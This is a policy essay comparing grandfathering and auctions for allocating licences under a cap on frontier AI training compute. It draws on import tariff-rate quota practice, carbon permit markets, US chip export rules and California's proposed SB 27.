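# Grandfathering or Auction: Allocating Licences for Frontier AI Training in the Light of Import-Quota Experience

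## What would a licence for an AI training run ration?

A training cap is a government limit on the computing power, or compute, used to train the most capable AI models. If AI companies wanted more compute than the cap allowed, the government would have to decide which of them got the capped amount. It could give free licences to the companies that already train such models, in proportion to their past compute use, which economists call grandfathering. It could also auction the licences. The main question is which developers could still train a frontier model under each rule.

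No government is known to have allocated a training cap as of early December 2026, so there is no direct evidence on how to do it. The closest long record comes from trade policy, where governments have limited imports of sugar, wheat and other goods for decades and have had to divide the permitted quantity among firms that wanted more of it. How much of that experience applies to AI depends on what a training licence would ration, and in which units.

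### Training runs

A training run produces an AI model by feeding data through many computer chips. The model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers, which the chips change repeatedly to improve its outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages. In pre-training, developers run huge quantities of text, images and other data through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for example by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. The data, labour and compute for a leading system built from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A frontier run is one large enough to produce a model that matches the most capable of its time.

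The same chips also do other work, such as computing a finished model's answers to customers' questions, known as inference. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes the AI company Anthropic, which describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and moves it among research, model development, customers and internal use. A company could therefore own all the chips it needed and still lack the right to train on them, and a regulator would have to know what the chips were doing. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell training from inference. It is harder to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, so a scheme that exempted safety work from the cap would be difficult to police.

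### Counting compute

The usual unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as an addition or multiplication. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, sets out two ways to estimate the total number of operations in a training run. The first multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the operations each chip can do per second, and the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed, together do 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ in about 29 days. The second method uses the size of the model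 and the amount of training data. A standard language model needs roughly six operations per parameter (one of its adjustable numbers) for each token, or word fragment, of training data, so a model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of data also needs about 10²⁶ operations. An inspector with both sets of records could compare the totals and ask about any large difference.

A regulator could also count in chip-hours. The run in the example takes about 69 million of them. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all the compute they use in chip-hours, weighted by type of chip. If a cap counted all chip-hours alike, the companies with the newest chips would get more training out of the same licence, because an hour on a new chip does far more computation than an hour on an old one.

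It is harder to decide which operations to include. When legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of all training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now also use a good deal of compute for post-training for reasoning and for models that generate training data for other models, which the rules often leave out. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to changing a deployed model's parameters, with specific exclusions. A licence that covered only pre-training would leave a growing part of the work uncapped and give companies a reason to move more work out of pre-training.

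### Why compute is the usual candidate for a limit

The standard argument for regulating compute comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024), which compares compute with the other inputs to AI. People can copy data, algorithms and trained models without depriving anyone else of them. Chips are physical objects, and a large training run needs thousands of them in a data centre that draws a lot of electricity, so an authority can detect it. An authority can also withhold chips from a user and measure how much computing they do. A handful of companies dominate several steps in making advanced chips, so governments have only a few places to watch.

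Sastry and colleagues' claim that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified" holds for a developer that counts its own operations, or for an inspector with access to the logs, but not for outsiders. In December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people outside the company had generally overestimated the compute behind its models, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. AI companies usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons. A government that wanted to divide a cap by past use would need a right to see the records, because public estimates could be badly wrong.

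The link between compute and capability has also loosened. McCandlish credited many of the recent gains to better algorithms, and warned that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss some capable models. Anthropic has suggested a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026. The safety report attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training and to extra compute when models are used. A training licence would therefore ration only an input to capability. Two developers with identical licences could end up with models of quite different strength, and the frontier could keep moving under a fixed cap as algorithms improved. Compute is still the easiest input to divide up, because it comes in countable units.

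### Standards licences and quota licences

The word "licence" covers two arrangements. A standards licence, such as a driving licence, goes to everyone who passes the test, and one driver's licence takes nothing from the next applicant. A quota licence is permission to use part of a capped total. In a fishery, for example, the authority fixes the tonnage of cod that the whole fleet may land in a year and divides it among the boats, so an extra tonne for one boat means a tonne less for the others.

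Trade law makes much the same distinction. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Import Licensing Procedures* has separate articles for automatic and non-automatic licensing. Under the agreement, licensing is automatic where approval "is granted in all cases", so a government can use it to track imports without limiting them. Import quotas need non-automatic licences.

The best-known compute rules set standards without limiting how many developers can train large models. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed that threshold by the end of 2028. Under a quota, developers would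 have to share a fixed total even as the number of models grew.

Some proposals to slow AI development would also set standards rather than divide a fixed total. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that each company might have to spend at least 70 per cent of its compute on outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research that it publishes, leaving 5 per cent for everything else. A company that doubled its stock of chips would double the compute in its 5 per cent without reducing what any other company could use. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a plan under which AI companies would agree to stop at common limits, based partly on how well their raw models predict text. All of them could reach those limits. Neither plan creates a stock of permissions to hand out, so neither raises the question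 of who should get them.

Grandfathering and auction are therefore rival answers to a problem that only a quota creates. But a standards licence can become a quota without anyone saying so. If a government promises to approve every safe model but its examiners can test only three a quarter, the examiners' time is capped, and whoever decides the order of the queue allocates it. Something similar can happen if officials keep the test secret. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) described a US system of model review whose framework the administration had not published by mid-October, so an outsider could not tell whether a developer that met every requirement would always get approval. If a regulator would not admit one more qualified applicant without taking something from a present holder, some rule of allocation is already in use, even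 if nobody has written it down.

### What a quota licence is worth

An import example shows why firms compete for quota licences. Suppose sugar costs 100 a tonne on the world market and a country lets in only 1,000 tonnes a year. At 100, the country's buyers would want much more than the quota, so they bid the home price up to 150, at which they want only 1,000 tonnes of imports. Licence holders can buy at 100 and sell at 150. They gain 50 a tonne, or 50,000 in all, only because imports are capped. Economists call this gain quota rent, or scarcity value.

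David Skully, in a study for the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service, gives the general rule that the rent on each unit is the home price minus the world price plus the import tariff, with the last two added together first. A tariff of 10 per cent on the licensed sugar would raise the importer's cost to 110 and cut the rent to 40 a tonne, while the treasury collected 10,000. If buyers wanted only 800 tonnes at the world price, the home price would stay at 100, the licences would be worth nothing, and it would hardly matter who held them. A training cap set above what developers wanted to use would likewise have no effect.

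Where the cap does bind, the government has to decide what happens to the 50,000.

Under grandfathering, the government gives the licences free to firms that imported sugar in some past period, in proportion to how much each imported. A firm with 40 per cent of past imports gets licences for 400 tonnes and 20,000 of the rent.

In an auction, the government sells the licences to the highest bidders. If enough bidders compete, they will pay close to 50 a tonne for the chance to earn 50, and nearly all of the 50,000 will go to the treasury.

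With a fee, the government sets the price of a licence. If it charges 30 a tonne, for example, 30,000 goes to the treasury and 20,000 stays with the holders. A fee below 50 leaves more applicants than licences, so the government still needs another rule to choose among them.

The home price is 150 in all three cases, as long as the holders use every licence, because the same 1,000 tonnes come in. Sugar buyers therefore have little reason to care which rule the government picks. Importers and the treasury do care, because the rule decides who gets the 50,000 in quota rent. The USDA Economic Research Service study traces the politics to this rent, noting that "many competing interests claim entitlement to quota rents".

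A licence for a frontier training run would also carry a rent, which would be the extra profit a developer made because the cap kept some rivals from training a comparable model. Training runs have no world market price, so nobody could calculate this rent as the gap between two prices. It would also differ between developers, whereas each licensed tonne of sugar earns about the same 50 whoever imports it. A developer with better algorithms, or with more customers waiting for the product, would profit more from the same 10²⁶ operations and could afford to bid more for them. No data exist on how large these differences would be.

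Frontier training runs are also harder to divide than sugar imports. An importer with a tenth of a sugar quota can still import sugar. But suppose a government capped AI training at 10²⁷ FLOP a year and a frontier run took 2 × 10²⁶, so the cap allowed five runs. If ten developers received equal shares, each would hold 10²⁶, half of what it needed, and the country would have no frontier run unless some developers pooled their licences or sold them to others. The government would therefore have to decide whether to license a number of operations or whole runs, a choice it can mostly avoid with sugar.

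## How is AI computing power rationed today, and who proposes to cap training?

Governments already ration the chips that developers use to train AI models and, in the United States, the release of finished models. Researchers, campaigners and a California senator have also proposed limits on training itself or on the research around it. Few of them specify who would get how much, so readers often have to infer the allocation rule from the proposal's design.

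### Chips

The United States has tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips several times since 2022, mainly to slow AI development in China. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration also tried a quota. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy freely, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Each country in the large middle group got a ceiling of about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027.

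The ceilings divided chips among countries but did not specify which developers in each country would get them. The Commerce Department was to approve purchases until a country reached its ceiling, in effect first come, first served. A company that equipped its data centre in 2025 would have left less of the country's allowance for a company that needed chips in 2027. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, so the ceilings never limited anyone's purchases and provide no evidence of how a compute quota works in practice.

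Later that year the administration decided to let the American chip designer Nvidia sell its H200 chip in China. The Commerce Department set conditions in January 2026. Officials would review each licence application separately, and total sales to China could not exceed half of the chip's sales to customers in the United States. The limit would therefore rise whenever American customers bought more. President Trump had also announced that the government would take 25 per cent of the revenue. This share worked like a fee, moving part of the quota rent from the seller to the treasury.

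The two conditions left Beijing to choose which Chinese companies would get the chips, since buyers also needed its approval to import them. Reuters reported in late January 2026 that Chinese officials had approved a first batch, mostly for a few large internet companies, while other firms waited for later approvals. A Chinese developer therefore needed approval from both governments, neither of which announced a formula for choosing between applicants. These were the terms at the start of 2026, and they may well have changed since, because both governments have revised their chip rules repeatedly.

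Fewer chips need not mean proportionally weaker models. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, argue that US export rules gave Chinese developers a strong reason to economise. Their example is DeepSeek, which matched frontier models at a fraction of the cost by activating only part of its model for each piece of text and compressing what the model keeps in memory. This single case cannot show how far DeepSeek would have got with unlimited chips, but it suggests that developers with small licences would put more effort into algorithms, which no licence covers.

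### The US review of new models

The American review of new models grew out of Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities that Anthropic announced in April 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which called for a voluntary framework and ruled out a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advised developers to prepare for classified benchmarking, meaning secret tests of a model's abilities, and to allow for up to 30 days of government access before a release. Another firm, Ropes & Gray, noted in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the National Security Agency would administer the tests.

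Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model, and the public lost access to both. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the think tank Center for American Progress, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had asked for the limit. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. OpenAI had waited about 12 days for permission that the law did not require.

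Officials finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August and kept it secret. The review covers models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, so the threshold rises as models improve. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported an exemption for cheaper models that anyone can download. The White House previewed the framework in August to a selected group of technology companies. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, smaller and open-source developers were generally not included. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right wrote to the White House to ask for the text, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers. A small developer might well be exempt, but it had no way to check what counted as "lower-cost".

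People with quite different politics call this a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) takes the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation of what its author had argued when Trump signed the order, that it set up a preapproval regime in all but name. The Center for American Progress points out that the White House now decides which standards a model must meet, who sees it early and when the company may sell it. The president could hold back one company's model and let a competitor release its own. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* similarly complains that the government can suspend a flagship product with little warning and under criteria the public has never seen.

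A writer at Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the order creates no mandatory licence and that the administration could not lawfully create one without a power granted by Congress, so the courts would quickly stop any attempt. That is a fair reading of the order, but the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic instead, which gave every other developer a reason to agree to the government's requests. In October the White House and several leading AI companies also published a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a voluntary step towards self-regulation.

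The review does not limit how much compute anyone trains with or how many models may pass. In running it, an American administration had no published rule for allocating permission, so it dealt with companies one at a time and explained the procedure to the largest ones first. A government that capped training without writing down an allocation rule could easily end up doing the same.

### Permits modelled on carbon markets

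*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph's article for the World Economic Forum, makes the proposal closest to an import quota. It is modelled on the European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005. The EU limits total emissions, issues permits that add up to the limit and lets polluters trade them. It issued too many permits at first, and the price crashed. After regulators tightened the limit, covered emissions fell to about 47 per cent below their starting level.

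For AI, a regulator would use compute thresholds and signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes. It would cap the total compute for such runs in each period and require developers to hold permits for them, counted in units of compute. Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the cap. Christoph adds a risk multiplier to the carbon model. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and the result would raise or lower the number of permits the developer needed for the same run.

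Suppose permits cost a dollar per 10¹⁸ operations. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would then need 100 million dollars in permits at a multiplier of 1. A careful developer with a multiplier of 0.8 would pay 80 million, and a careless one with 1.5 would pay 150 million. Better safeguards could therefore save the careless developer 70 million dollars on that run, and Christoph hopes developers would invest in safety to cut their permit costs.

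The article does not discuss that better safeguards, by lowering the multiplier, would loosen the cap. If the regulator issues permits for 10²⁷ FLOP and every developer earns a multiplier of 0.8, the industry can train with 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP. To keep a firm ceiling on operations, the regulator would have to issue fewer permits as the multipliers fell. The evaluators would also influence how much training each developer can do, since a lower multiplier allows more training with the same permits.

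Christoph doesn't say who would initially get the permits, only that developers "obtain" them. He does expect permit auctions to raise money, which could pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them, so the regulator would presumably sell at least some of the permits. Because holders could trade permits, Christoph expects the market to move them to their most valuable uses.

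Christoph also gives reasons for caution. Compute, unlike carbon emissions, is not itself a harm. Developers might split a large run into pieces that each stay below the threshold, and the monitoring could turn into government surveillance of private research. Christoph is more optimistic about measurement because cloud providers already record use down to the chip-hour. Those records help with developers who rent their chips, but an inspector would have no outside supplier's bills to compare with the logs of a developer that owns its data centres.

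Bornstein and Bedi also want a cap with tradable allowances, but for running models rather than training them. They are concerned less with dangerous models than with energy use and with the academics and small companies that cannot afford to compete. A cap on training alone would leave out a large amount of computation. They put an average query to a large model at about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations and OpenAI's traffic at 2.5 billion queries a day. That comes to roughly 7 × 10²⁶ operations a year, which they round up to 10²⁷, about the size they expect the largest training runs to reach soon.

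Before presenting their own scheme, they review how carbon markets give allowances away, and here they write grandfathering as a formula:

A = γ × H

A company's free allowance, A, is its emissions in a past base period, H, multiplied by γ, a number between 0 and 1 that the regulator lowers over time. A company that emitted 1,000 tonnes in the base period gets 900 when γ is 0.9 and 800 when the regulator cuts γ to 0.8. Every company's allowance shrinks at the same rate, so the largest past emitter keeps the largest share. Under a training cap, H would be each developer's past training compute. Bornstein and Bedi do not recommend the formula. They cite research that found grandfathering less effective than other methods at encouraging investment in efficient technology, and less popular with policymakers.

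The more common method of free allocation is benchmarking. The regulator sets a standard for emissions per unit of output, often close to what the best plants achieve, and multiplies it by the firm's output. If the benchmark is 1.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, a mill that makes 1,000 tonnes gets 1,800 allowances, however much it emits, and a clean mill can sell those it doesn't need. A similar rule could work for running models, where the regulator could count answers or words. It is hard to see how it would work for training, because a training run produces a single model and there is no agreed unit for measuring the amount of model produced. A government that wanted to give training licences away would probably have to base them on past use.

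Carbon regulators give allowances away mainly because they fear that high carbon costs would drive factories to countries with looser rules. AI developers could ask for free training licences on the same ground. Lifland and colleagues dispute part of this reasoning, arguing that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and might steal American algorithms, both of which would then be less advanced. If they are right, a government has less reason to fear that other countries will overtake its own developers, but a particular company might still move abroad.

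In *AI 2040: Plan A*, an international plan from the same group, the AI Futures Project, governments agree to slow frontier AI development before any country passes serious rules at home. Under an international cap, governments would first have to divide the total among countries, as the Biden administration did with chips, and each country would then have to divide its share among its developers. A country could auction its share even if its neighbour gave licences to established companies.

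The economists Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) also consider state-issued compute permits as a way to share out wealth. Their *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* surveys policies for an economy in which AI can do nearly all work. They expect most income to go eventually to the owners of chips and robots. They think inequality is most likely to fall permanently if governments tax capital and share the proceeds, or give everyone a stake in capital.

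### Training licences without a fixed total

Some campaigners for strict control of AI want training licences without a quota. The campaign group ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning national AI safety institutes into independent regulators that issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need a training licence for any model above 10²⁵ FLOP and would have to present detailed risk management plans, including shutdown procedures. Cloud providers and data centres above 10¹⁷ operations a second would need a compute licence and would have to track their hardware and know who their customers are. The third licence would cover applications that companies build on a licensed model.

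ControlAI sets no limit on the number of training licences, so its training licence is a standards licence. The compute licence would apply even to small clusters. A hundred chips that each do 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to reach the threshold, though at full speed they would need more than three years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

ControlAI's prohibitions would probably limit developers more than the licences. They cover any system that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, and AI systems that improve other AI systems. Such a ban applies to all developers equally, so nobody has to decide who gets a share. The same is true of the temporary pause on frontier progress that Lifland and colleagues list as their simplest option, and of SB 11, a moratorium bill that a California legislator introduced in December 2026.

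### Caps set as a percentage of each company's compute

By late 2026, the proposals with the most momentum in the United States would limit the share of its own compute a company may use for research. Dean and Larsen published the most detailed version in November. Each company would sort its logged computing jobs by whether they make AI more capable, and publish the totals after an independent audit. Their example company uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities research and 19 per cent for serving customers, and the rest goes to safety checks, other research and idle machines. They would cap the capabilities share at 15 per cent, so the example company would have to cut that work by more than three quarters.

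Dean and Larsen's cap covers any job that improves AI capabilities, including training runs, experiments with algorithms, the production of training data and the AI agents that a company's own researchers use. They admit that they cannot define this category precisely and that it has many edge cases. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. They published the plan quickly and have little confidence in its details.

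The rule sets each company's research allowance at 15 per cent of the compute it has. This is the grandfathering formula with 15 per cent in place of γ and present compute in place of past emissions. Companies bought most of their present chips in earlier years, so the rule hands out permission to do research in proportion to past investment in hardware, even though every company faces the same percentage.

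In the example in the previous section, 100,000 chips completed a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. Suppose one company has a million such chips and another has 100,000. With no cap, both can finish the run within the month, though the smaller company needs all its chips and the larger only a tenth. Under a 15 per cent cap, the larger company may use 150,000 chips for research and can still do the run in 29 days. The smaller company may use only 15,000, so the same run would take it more than six months and leave no chips for experiments.

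To get back to a month, the smaller company would need about 670,000 chips and would have to use 570,000 of them for other work, which in practice means serving customers. A company with a large business serving AI models would gain research allowance with every new customer, while one that had spent nearly everything on research would have almost none. Unless the rules excluded idle machines, a company might also raise its total by buying chips and leaving them switched off, though at 15 per cent it would have to buy nearly seven chips for each one it wanted to use for research.

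Unlike a true quota, a percentage cap has no fixed total. Its base also changes, since chips that a company buys this year raise its allowance at once. In trade terms, this is the fastest form of updating, and it gives companies a reason to buy more hardware. Classic grandfathering does not, because it uses an old base period that companies can no longer affect.

California is the first state where such a cap has reached a legislature. State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026 and announced it in a video, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*. White (2026) reported in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the bill would combine limits on computing resources with transparency rules, and that Becker presented it with the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

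Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support SB 27 and have advised one of its sponsors, give the fullest account of its terms in *Analyzing SB 27*. From 1 April 2027 the bill would let a covered developer use only a set percentage of its compute for frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. A second rule would make a developer wait before using a new model to speed up its own research. The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait.

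The cap covers a developer only if it has spent more than a billion dollars on frontier research in the past 12 months, counting compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A newcomer that has raised 800 million dollars may therefore use all its chips for training, while an established rival with the same number of chips may use only the set share.

This exemption is more generous than a newcomer reserve in an import quota. The government has to take such a reserve out of everyone else's share, so established importers resist it. Under SB 27, exempting newcomers takes nothing directly from the large developers, because there is no total to share. But a newcomer that grows past the billion-dollar line could face a sudden cut. If the legislature set the research limit at 15 per cent, a developer that used 80 per cent of its compute for research would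 lose about four fifths of that research compute just as it was catching up. Some companies would surely stop short of the line, or arrange their accounts to appear below it.

Lifland and colleagues expect this kind of avoidance. Only spending on models above 10²⁵ FLOP counts towards the billion, so a company could move research to smaller models and no longer be covered by the cap. Even a covered company could do some of its research with models below the line, since the cap and the waiting period apply only to larger ones. Algorithms have improved so fast that a new model below 10²⁵ FLOP can probably beat the older, larger ones that a waiting period of several months would allow. Startups could also use the big developers' models for AI research without any waiting period, and the work would not count towards the big developers' caps. Lifland and colleagues worry that the big developers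 would then get the results, and would remove or revise the 10²⁵ exemption.

The measurement rules also affect how much each company gets. The bill counts operations and lets each developer choose how to count them. A developer with many types of chip has more room than a developer with one type to pick the method, and assign its chips to jobs, so that its research share looks as small as possible. Independent checks of the reports begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and until then a company's research allowance depends on figures that it calculates itself. The main deterrent is a fine for each violation and each day of up to a million dollars or a percentage of worldwide revenue that the bill has yet to fix, whichever is greater.

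SB 27 restricts only the frontier companies and leaves their smaller challengers alone. For that reason Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a clause-by-clause commentary on the California bills, rejects in advance the common criticism that AI regulation protects the companies that already dominate. Mowshowitz has the stronger argument when covered developers are compared with exempt ones. Among the covered companies, though, the percentage favours whoever has the most chips, and the bill would tend to preserve the order in which they entered 2027.

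From July 2027 the California Office of Emergency Services could go beyond percentages and limit the pace of AI progress in other ways. Mowshowitz reads the bill as allowing absolute limits on how capable models may become.

Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported that members of both parties in Congress have drafted a Great American AI Act, which would block for three years any state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. If passed as written, the act could override a cap like California's, but nobody had formally introduced the draft by early December.

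## How do governments hand out import quota licences?

Most proposals for limiting AI training leave open who would get how much. Trade officials decide this every year for import quotas on cheese, beef, sugar and hundreds of other farm goods, and publish most of their rules.

### The tariff-rate quota

Many farm goods are now imported under a tariff-rate quota (TRQ), which allows a set quantity to enter each year at a low tariff and applies a higher tariff to anything beyond it. In July, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) announced how much sugar each supplying country could sell at the low rate in the year from October 2026, and how much would go to whoever shipped first.

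Tariff-rate quotas (TRQs) became standard in farm trade after the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which ended in 1994. Negotiators agreed to replace import bans and fixed quotas with high tariffs, and added a low-tariff quantity so that some trade would continue. That quantity had to equal at least 5 per cent of what the country had consumed in 1986 to 1988, according to *Tariff Implementation Issues* (2019), a paper the United States submitted to the WTO.

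The higher tariff limits what a licence can be worth. Take the earlier sugar example, with a world price of 100, a low tariff of 10 per cent, a quota of 1,000 tonnes and a home price of 150. If the higher tariff is 80 per cent, sugar beyond the quota costs 180 and nobody imports any, so the TRQ works like a fixed quota and a licence earns 40 a tonne. If the higher tariff is 30 per cent, importers can bring in any amount at 130, so the home price drops to 130 and a licence earns only 20 a tonne. Skully (1999) shows in *The Economics of TRQ Administration* that the rent can never exceed the gap between the two tariffs. A government could design a training cap the same way, by letting developers buy extra operations at a penalty price. An absolute cap would put no such limit on the value of a licence.

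### Seven methods

The WTO distinguishes seven main ways of running a TRQ, which the USDA Economic Research Service's *TRQ Administrative Methods* sets out.

Under the *applied tariff* method, the government does not enforce the limit. Anyone may import any amount at the low tariff, so the government does not need to share out the quota. It can bring back the higher tariff at any time.

*First come, first served* is also open to everyone. Customs officers count shipments as they arrive until the quota is full, and later shipments pay the higher tariff. A firm's share depends on how quickly it can get its goods to the border. The Biden administration's ceilings on chip exports would have worked much the same way.

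With *licence on demand*, importers apply in advance for the quantity they want. If requests exceed the quota, officials usually cut them all by the same proportion. The British government's *UK tariff rate quotas 2025* (2025) lists an "allocation coefficient" for this purpose. One of its poultry quotas offers 79,250 kilograms a quarter. If importers asked for 158,500, the coefficient would be 50 per cent and a firm that wanted 10,000 kilograms would get 5,000. A firm that expected this would ask for 20,000. Deposits make such inflated requests more expensive. The Rural Payments Agency's *Notice to traders* on British milk quotas gives importers a week in September 2026 to apply for two of them, and the agency rejects any deposit or proof of trade that arrives late.

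In an *auction*, qualified firms bid up the price until their total requests fit the quota. El Salvador, Iceland and Panama have used only this method in recent years.

Governments allocate licences to historical importers by grandfathering. Firms that imported nothing in the base period get none, and current demand does not affect the allocation.

Some governments leave the importing to a *state trading body*, which decides how much to buy and from whom. Skully's example is the Japanese Food Agency, which handled wheat. Others give the licences to a *producer group*, such as an association of the farmers who compete with the imports. The group decides who imports, and the farmers collect the quota rent as partial compensation for the competition.

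Skully separates allocation methods that follow an algorithm from those that leave the choice to an official or an association. First-come-first-served, licence on demand and historical allocation follow algorithms, so a disappointed applicant can check the result. State trading and producer groups are discretionary. The American review of new AI models is closer to the discretionary methods because its criteria are unpublished.

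Governments often add conditions to the main method. Some cap the share one firm can hold, and others require importers to buy a certain amount from domestic farmers before they can get a licence.

### How common each method is

In 1999, WTO members had 1,368 notified tariff-rate quotas. They did not enforce roughly half of them, and allocated almost half of the rest by licence on demand. In 2000, they auctioned 42 of 1,379, or about 3 per cent.

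Allocation methods had changed little by 2016, the last year covered by the US paper to the WTO, which uses WTO secretariat figures. Forty members together had more than 1,000 TRQs. Nearly half ran as applied tariffs. Licence on demand was the next most common method, and first come, first served was also common. Historical allocation and mixed methods together made up only about 12 per cent.

Grandfathering and auctions, the two rules economists compare most often, are both unusual in farm trade. When governments do ration imports, their most common method is to let firms request as much as they want and then cut every request back. That suits cheese, which a firm can import in almost any amount, but not frontier training runs, which are much harder to divide.

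Most tariff-rate quotas (TRQs) do little rationing. A January 2021 report from the USDA Economic Research Service classed only 22 per cent as binding, meaning importers used most of the quota and the goods were still cheaper than the domestic product. In another 13 per cent, importers used less than 65 per cent of the quota although importing would have been profitable, which suggests the allocation procedure or some other barrier held imports back. A training cap that constrained developers would resemble the binding 22 per cent, so counts of all TRQs are a rough guide at best.

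Comparisons of how much of each kind of quota importers use are also unreliable. Between 2007 and 2016 importers used an average of 67 per cent under historical allocation, 59 per cent under auctions, 53 per cent under licence on demand and 44 per cent under first come, first served. Late reports lowered some of these averages, most obviously for first come, first served, where the recorded figure fell from 50 per cent in 2015 to 6 per cent in 2016. More importantly, governments choose the method product by product. They tend to allocate quotas for sensitive goods to state traders and producer groups, and those goods often have the biggest price gap and the most eager importers. The USDA Economic Research Service therefore warns against ranking the methods by these figures.

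### Dividing a quota by past imports

The historical formula is simple:

licence = quota × (the firm's imports in the base period ÷ all imports in the base period)

Suppose a government sets a sugar import quota of 1,000 tonnes and allocates licences in proportion to each firm's imports the year before. That year, Firm A imported 1,000 tonnes, B 600 and C 400. A imported half the total, so it gets licences for 500 tonnes, while B gets 300 and C gets 200. Firm D, which started up after that year, gets nothing.

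With a fixed base period, these numbers stay the same every year. A keeps its 500 tonnes even if it loses most of its customers, and C still gets only 200 tonnes if its number of customers triples.

A government can also update the base, for instance by using last year's imports each time. If all three firms use their licences in full, last year's imports were 500, 300 and 200 tonnes, and the formula gives the same result again. The shares change only when a firm doesn't use its full licence or imports outside the quota. If B imports only 150 tonnes, the total falls to 850, and the next year A gets about 588 tonnes, C about 235 and B about 176.

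Updating can also let in firm D if D can import without a licence, as it can under a TRQ. Suppose D pays the higher tariff on 100 tonnes and the others use their full licences. If the formula counts all imports, the total is 1,100 tonnes and D gets about 91 tonnes the next year, while A drops to about 455. If officials count only licensed imports, D still gets nothing. Under an absolute quota, D could not import at all, so it could never build up a record. An absolute cap on frontier training would put a new AI developer in the same position, unless the government gave credit for smaller runs outside the cap.

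A use-it-or-lose-it rule penalises licence holders who import less than a set share of their allocation. If that share is 85 per cent, B has to import at least 255 of its 300 tonnes. Under a strict version, B would lose the whole licence if it imported 250. Under plain updating, it would still get about 263 tonnes, because its new allocation would depend on its share of total imports.

Canada has recently tightened such rules for the dairy quotas it agreed under the CPTPP, a trade pact among Pacific countries and Britain. Global Affairs Canada's *Message to industry* (2026) lists a penalty for firms that chronically return their allocations and a special procedure for quotas that importers have used less than 60 per cent for three years running. Firms with calendar-year quotas must now return what they don't need by 1 May instead of 1 August, which gives others three more months to use it.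 Timing would matter even more for AI, because a developer that received an unused training licence late in the year might not have the chips and data ready in time.

### What trade law requires

Under Article 3.5 of the WTO agreement on import licensing, a government that allocates quota licences should consider each applicant's past imports, including whether it fully used its earlier licences in a recent period. If it did not, officials must examine the reasons. They must also consider giving new importers a reasonable share and issuing licences in "economic quantities", presumably amounts large enough to be worth shipping.

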